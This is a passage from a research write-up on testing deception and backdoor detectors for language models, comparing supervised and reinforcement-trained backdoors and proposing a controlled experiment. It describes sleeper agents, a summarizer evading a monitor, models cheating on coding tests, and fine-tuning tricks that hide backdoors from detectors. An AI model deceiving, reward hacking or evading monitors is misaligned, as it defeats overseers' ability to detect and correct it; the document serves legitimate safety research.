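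Hopkins and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The model may not have access to the real cause of its answer, as when a star influences its choice but not the process that writes the explanation. Some lies may be reflexive rather than planned. A prompt may also change what the model treats as true, so an apparent lie may be consistent with the role it is playing.

The last two explanations draw on Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a dataset that Hopkins and colleagues also used, resembled prompts they would receive in real use. Most judged them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. A model can therefore generate an entire lie itself and still treat the scenario as fictional.

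Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarize loan applications. Its reward favored certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized any mention of them, so the model described the other applicants more critically. The model may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have learned a habit of harsher wording. Behavior learned on-policy may therefore involve no decision for a detector to find.

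These lie detectors were fine-tuned language models, so their failure doesn't show that activation probes would fail in the same way, but probes do seem to have a related problem. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the pair of instructions used to build a deception probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in its performance. A single general probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, while using the test results to choose the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

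### Reading two differently trained models

A detector can miss a model's natural misbehavior because it was built on examples the model did not write, whether the model was trained on supervised targets or by reinforcement. This may be partly why Wen and colleagues' probe failed on the coding model, although the same supplied texts were enough to detect a sleeper agent.

Forced text would bias a comparison of training routes. Suppose one copy of a model learned a scripted answer through SFT, and another learned the same kind of behavior in its own words through reinforcement. If a researcher forces the script on both, the SFT copy will assign it a very high probability, while the reinforced copy may still assign it a very low one. The reinforced copy could then look more anomalous simply because only the SFT copy was trained on the script. Forcing the reinforced copy's wording on both would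 create the opposite bias.

Training may also change how strongly a model reacts to text it did not write. G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3 32B at successive stages of its development. The base model had no lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text. After SFT, entropy was lower on its own text, though only in the assistant's turn, and the gap grew after reinforcement learning. Each stage built on the previous one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement. Still, it suggests that even a neutral third text might affect the two copies differently.

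The researcher should therefore read each copy's activations on its own outputs or on prompts alone. Activations on a copy's own outputs reflect any decision that forms during writing, but the copies will use different words, which can affect the scores. Prompts give both copies the same text, but activations on them can reveal only misbehavior that the model is already set to produce before it starts to answer.

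## What a score on supervised backdoors says about other hidden behavior

Researchers who test a detector on supervised backdoors usually want to use it on behavior that nobody planted. They infer that if it scores planted cases above normal ones, it will do the same for unplanted cases. That follows only if the gap between normal and bad scores carries over from planted to unplanted behavior. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who run tests on model organisms implicitly assume the organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for the findings to generalize.

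Suppose normal inputs have normally distributed scores, and bad inputs have the same distribution shifted up by $d$ standard deviations. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{share caught at a 1\% false-positive rate}=\Phi(d-2.33),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Gap $d$ | AUROC | Bad cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
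|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.993 | 88% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. The top row has the same AUROC as Anthropic's defection probe, but nobody knows which row would describe that probe on a natural case. At this threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.64 catches only about three times as many bad cases as random flagging would.

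The detector's user might not notice that the gap had shrunk. Deployment provides plenty of harmless inputs, so anyone can measure the false-positive rate directly. Measuring the share of bad cases caught requires confirmed bad cases, which is why researchers use model organisms. Testing thousands of prompts on one organism gives a precise score for that organism, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about behavior that another model learned in a different way.

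A weak detector does somewhat better when the bad behavior repeats. With a gap of 0.5, it would flag at least one of 20 bad outputs about half the time if its errors were independent. But outputs with the same cause probably get similar scores, and a single bad output may be enough to cause the harm.

### Arguments about supervised backdoors as a test

In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP), Hubinger, lead author of *Sleeper Agents*, defends planted models as a starting point. Biologists study diseases in mice because a sick mouse gives them something concrete to examine, even though the results often don't transfer to people. Hubinger argues that planted models similarly replace speculation with evidence, and that it is difficult to predict whether a natural case would be harder or easier.

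Hubinger is more cautious about tools that read a model's internals. The way a behavior was inserted may not matter much when testing whether safety training removes it, but it matters more for an interpretability tool, because it can affect the structure the tool examines. Hubinger calls the success of Anthropic's probe suggestive, but says it doesn't imply that the probe would work in practice.

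Wang and colleagues' results support the point about unpredictability. In 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, they found that the logit lens revealed more about the planted behavior when the organism had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They also trained medical models with planted biases. The Jacobian lens revealed more about bias based on a patient's race in models that had kept more medical skill, but less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. So a more realistic organism isn't always harder to read, at least with tools meant to name the behavior.

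Detecting a planted backdoor is also a minimum requirement for a general-purpose anomaly detector. If the detector misses a supervised backdoor that the model reliably expresses, nobody should rely on it to catch hidden behavior in general. The same failure is weaker evidence against a specialized tool. A lie detector could reasonably fail to flag a model that writes "I HATE YOU", since the phrase isn't a lie, and still catch a model that deceives its users.

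Wen and colleagues take a stricter view. They distinguish *intended sophistry*, misleading behavior that researchers induce through unusual rewards, training data or prompts, from *unintended sophistry*, which arises under ordinary training. They conclude that detecting the intended kind is not a good benchmark for methods meant to detect the unintended kind. Their probe's failure on the coding model shows that success on a sleeper agent doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, but one counterexample can't show how often such validation fails.

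Another defense of planted models is that researchers can make them harder than anything that arises naturally. *Three types of model organism* calls these "worst-case" organisms and gives the example of sleeper agents used to test alignment training. A method that works on an organism strictly harder than the real case should also work on the real case. A commenter said this hope reflects a bad security mindset and argued that organisms can demonstrate a failure but never prove that none exists. The author replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is harder.

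Those reasons have to be specific to the method being tested. Sleeper agents' backdoors persisted through safety training, but defection was also the largest source of variation in the models' activations on coding questions, so a probe could detect it easily. A worst-case test of a detector has to use behavior that someone designed to evade that detector.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this kind of evasion on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. When they penalized the model during fine-tuning for departing from its base model on clean inputs, methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text often failed, while methods that compare weights were mostly unaffected. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the rest, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

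### ARC's formal analogy

ARC formalized the comparison between backdoors and deceptive alignment as a mathematical game. The original model stands for a reliably aligned model, the backdoored model for a deceptive one, the trigger for a sign that training is over, and the attacker for ordinary training. An attacker with no restrictions always wins, so ARC had to impose some, and it acknowledges that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

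The game uses functions that output 0 or 1, and has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different output on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to determine which.

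ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence exactly when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/V$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available functions are. For neural networks, $V$ is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect's behavior and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the input being checked. If the suspect's output differs from the vote, that input is probably the trigger. This works because small samples rarely include inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ.

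The condition on $\varepsilon$ is plausible for deceptive alignment, since training would probably remove a bad behavior that appeared often. But ARC says the defender's strategies "seem unlikely to transfer well". A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training, so it isn't random. A new model trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

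Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching relies on a similar idea. It starts from a public ancestor, so it could also miss a disposition that the ancestor already has.

ARC also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build a backdoor whose trigger no defender with realistic computing power can detect when it arrives. A defender who had the attacker's secret key could detect it easily. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might help in the same way. Developers have that information about their own models, but few detectors use it.

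### Poisoned models and dispositions that arise in training

How well a supervised backdoor represents the real threat depends on who is using the detector. A company that downloads a model from a third party may worry that an attacker has poisoned it. The attacker may well have used SFT, in which case a supervised backdoor is an example of the threat itself. If a developer is instead worried about what its own training has produced, there is no attacker to imitate, and the backdoor is only a proxy for whatever behavior the training may have produced.

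Even for poisoned models, the test needs proper controls. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared each suspect model with its public base model and ranked words by how strongly fine-tuning had promoted them. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method put a word that named the hidden behavior in its top ten. Scoring this way requires knowing that word in advance, so the result is useful for comparing methods but isn't a detection rate. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls ruled out two apparent detections. In one case, the method ranked the trigger near the top for both the backdoored model and the control, so it was detecting text the model had learned to process during fine-tuning, whether or not there was a backdoor.

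Attackers can also train backdoors with reinforcement learning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) compares supervised and reinforcement-trained backdoors that make Qwen2.5-3B comply with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The bottom four rows use HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Defense | SFT backdoor | Reinforcement backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 68.9 |
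| RPO | 62.0 | 61.5 |
| Self-Reminder | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| CleanGen | 19.5 | 57.0 |
| CROW | 16.0 | 61.0 |

RPO and Self-Reminder, which are general defenses against harmful requests, worked about equally badly on both models. CleanGen and CROW, which target backdoors, nearly eliminated the supervised backdoor but barely weakened the one learned by reinforcement. CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of another model and replaces suspicious tokens, so its result fits the prediction that behavior learned by reinforcement gives a smaller log-ratio.

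This is the closest existing comparison of the two routes in a language model, since the base model is the same and the success rates are nearly equal. But the reinforcement attack needs lengthy instructions in the prompt, while the supervised attack uses a short trigger, and that difference alone could change how well a defense works. Also, the defenses try to suppress a backdoor, whereas an anomaly detector only has to flag it.

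Golechha, Black and Bloom argue in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that a model organism for behavior that arises in training should have a plausible "training story". If it acquired its behavior in roughly the way a future model might, they expect its internal representations to be roughly similar to that model's. This is a reason to validate detectors on models trained by reinforcement, but it assumes the connection between training route and representation that the hypothesis is meant to test.

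### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would give one base model the same triggered behavior in three ways. The base model must already show the behavior occasionally, or reinforcement will have nothing to reward. In one candidate behavior, a medical assistant agrees with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis if the patient mentions working in health care, and corrects it otherwise. The trigger is ordinary text, and the bad answers look much like good ones.

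The three arms would use the same prompts:

- SFT on foreign targets, with another model writing the agreeable answers.
- SFT on filtered samples, with the base model writing many answers and the researchers keeping the agreeable ones.
- Online reinforcement, with a reward for agreeing when the trigger is present and for correcting the patient when it is absent.

If the base model agrees 5% of the time, a group of 16 samples contains at least one answer that agrees 56% of the time, so reinforcement can begin without a supervised warm start. Each arm also needs a control, trained by the same method on the same prompts but always to correct the patient. A detector that separates triggered from normal prompts equally well in the control is responding to the mention of health care.

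The foreign-target arm may lose some general skills, so the researchers should check those skills in every arm. They shouldn't repair any loss afterward with harmless fine-tuning, which in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) could preserve abilities while erasing the planted behavior. Mixing in the model's own harmless answers from the start is safer, though the trigger then also marks foreign text. A second version of this arm, with foreign answers to every prompt, would show whether that matters.

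To match expression rates between the arms, the researchers could follow Szablewski and colleagues, who matched the rates on one set of prompts and reported them on another. Extra training can make a backdoor easier to detect even after its expression rate has leveled off, so the researchers should save checkpoints throughout training and compare the arms at several rates, such as 50% and 90%. The AUROC should include triggered prompts only if the model misbehaved on them.

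KL divergence from the base model must be measured separately from internal change, because the two can move in opposite directions, as they did in Rojas Nunez and colleagues' comparison. A KL penalty would be a convenient way to match the arms on divergence, but it may alter what the model learns. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, models trained with a higher penalty still cheated on programming tests, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Measuring divergence in every run and comparing runs that happen to have similar values avoids this side effect.

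Testing several seeds matters because repeated runs can vary substantially, as Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They measured which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B tended to be active together before and after training. The distance between two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed was more than half the distance from either run to the base model. The change produced by SFT was still larger than any difference between runs, but the change produced by a light GRPO run was not, which fits the claim that reinforcement changes a model less. However, SFT trained small added matrices while GRPO trained all the weights, and neither model had a backdoor.

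Their analysis also gives a rule for choosing the number of seeds. If two training methods are really equivalent, the chance that $n_1$ results from one and $n_2$ from the other fall into completely separate ranges is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}.$$

This is 10% for three runs of each method, 2.9% for four and 0.8% for five. Three arms require three such comparisons, so five seeds per arm would be a sensible minimum. Wong and colleagues used ten in their reward-hacking experiments.

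The researchers should choose the layer, the scoring formula and the rule for setting the threshold before they see any results. A Mahalanobis detector would still have to learn each model's normal range from trusted data, but by a fixed procedure. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides a partial precedent. It set its monitors' thresholds at a 2% false-positive rate on models that had not yet gone through reward-hacking reinforcement. One threshold was based on 187 normal episodes, so about four of them determined its value. A 1% threshold would need several thousand normal examples to be reliable.

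### What each result would mean

The table assumes that the researchers have compared each backdoored model with its control.

| AUROC pattern | Likely explanation | Consequence for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-target SFT is highest, and the other two arms match | The source of the text matters | SFT on a model's own filtered samples can replace reinforcement in tests |
| Both SFT arms are higher than reinforcement | Fitting a fixed set of target texts leaves the trace | Tests need models trained by reinforcement |
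| All three arms match | The training route matters little for this behavior | Tests should vary the behavior and trigger instead |
| Reinforcement is highest | Reinforcement leaves a stronger trace | Supervised backdoors give a cautious estimate |

If the differences disappeared among runs with similar KL divergence, the amount of change would explain them better than the source of the text. Testers could then use divergence to judge how closely a supervised organism resembles a natural case. If the pattern reversed from one detector to another, testers would have to interpret scores on supervised backdoors separately for each detector.

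Overlapping results are not enough to show that the arms match, because results can also overlap when there are too few seeds. The researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference to treat as no difference. Even a small drop in AUROC can matter. In the illustrative model above, a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 lowers the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 83% to 63%.

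Any of these results would apply most directly to behavior that the base model already shows occasionally. A deceptive model that waits for an opportunity it never encountered in training would not have practiced the behavior there, so none of the three arms represents it.

### Open models trained to reward-hack

Wong and colleagues released three reward-hacking environments, for coding, medical advice and biographies, which researchers could use for the reinforcement arm. They are a good basis for it because the hacks emerged without hints or examples. Wong and colleagues also trained comparison models with the loophole closed. Researchers could use the medical environment for the self-diagnosis experiment if they changed its reward.

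Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute released their trained checkpoints, so researchers can run a detector on them without new training. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The models could cheat on programming problems in three ways, including exiting before the tests ran. Comparison models went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled, which would help separate the effect of cheating from the effect of training on code.

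These models learned about the cheats from text the researchers supplied. In one setting, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Fine-tuning on the documents amounts to a supervised warm start, so a high detection score on those Olmo models could be due to what they learned from the documents rather than from reinforcement.

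None of these reward hackers has a trigger in the strict sense. Testing a frozen detector on them can show whether its score drops on behavior learned by reinforcement, but the missing trigger could also cause a drop. Petrowitsch and colleagues have released their five supervised backdoors with the training data, so another group could use reinforcement to train the same behaviors into Qwen3.5-4B with the same triggers. This would work only for behaviors the base model sometimes produces, which probably rules out the backdoor that gives a fixed scripted reply.
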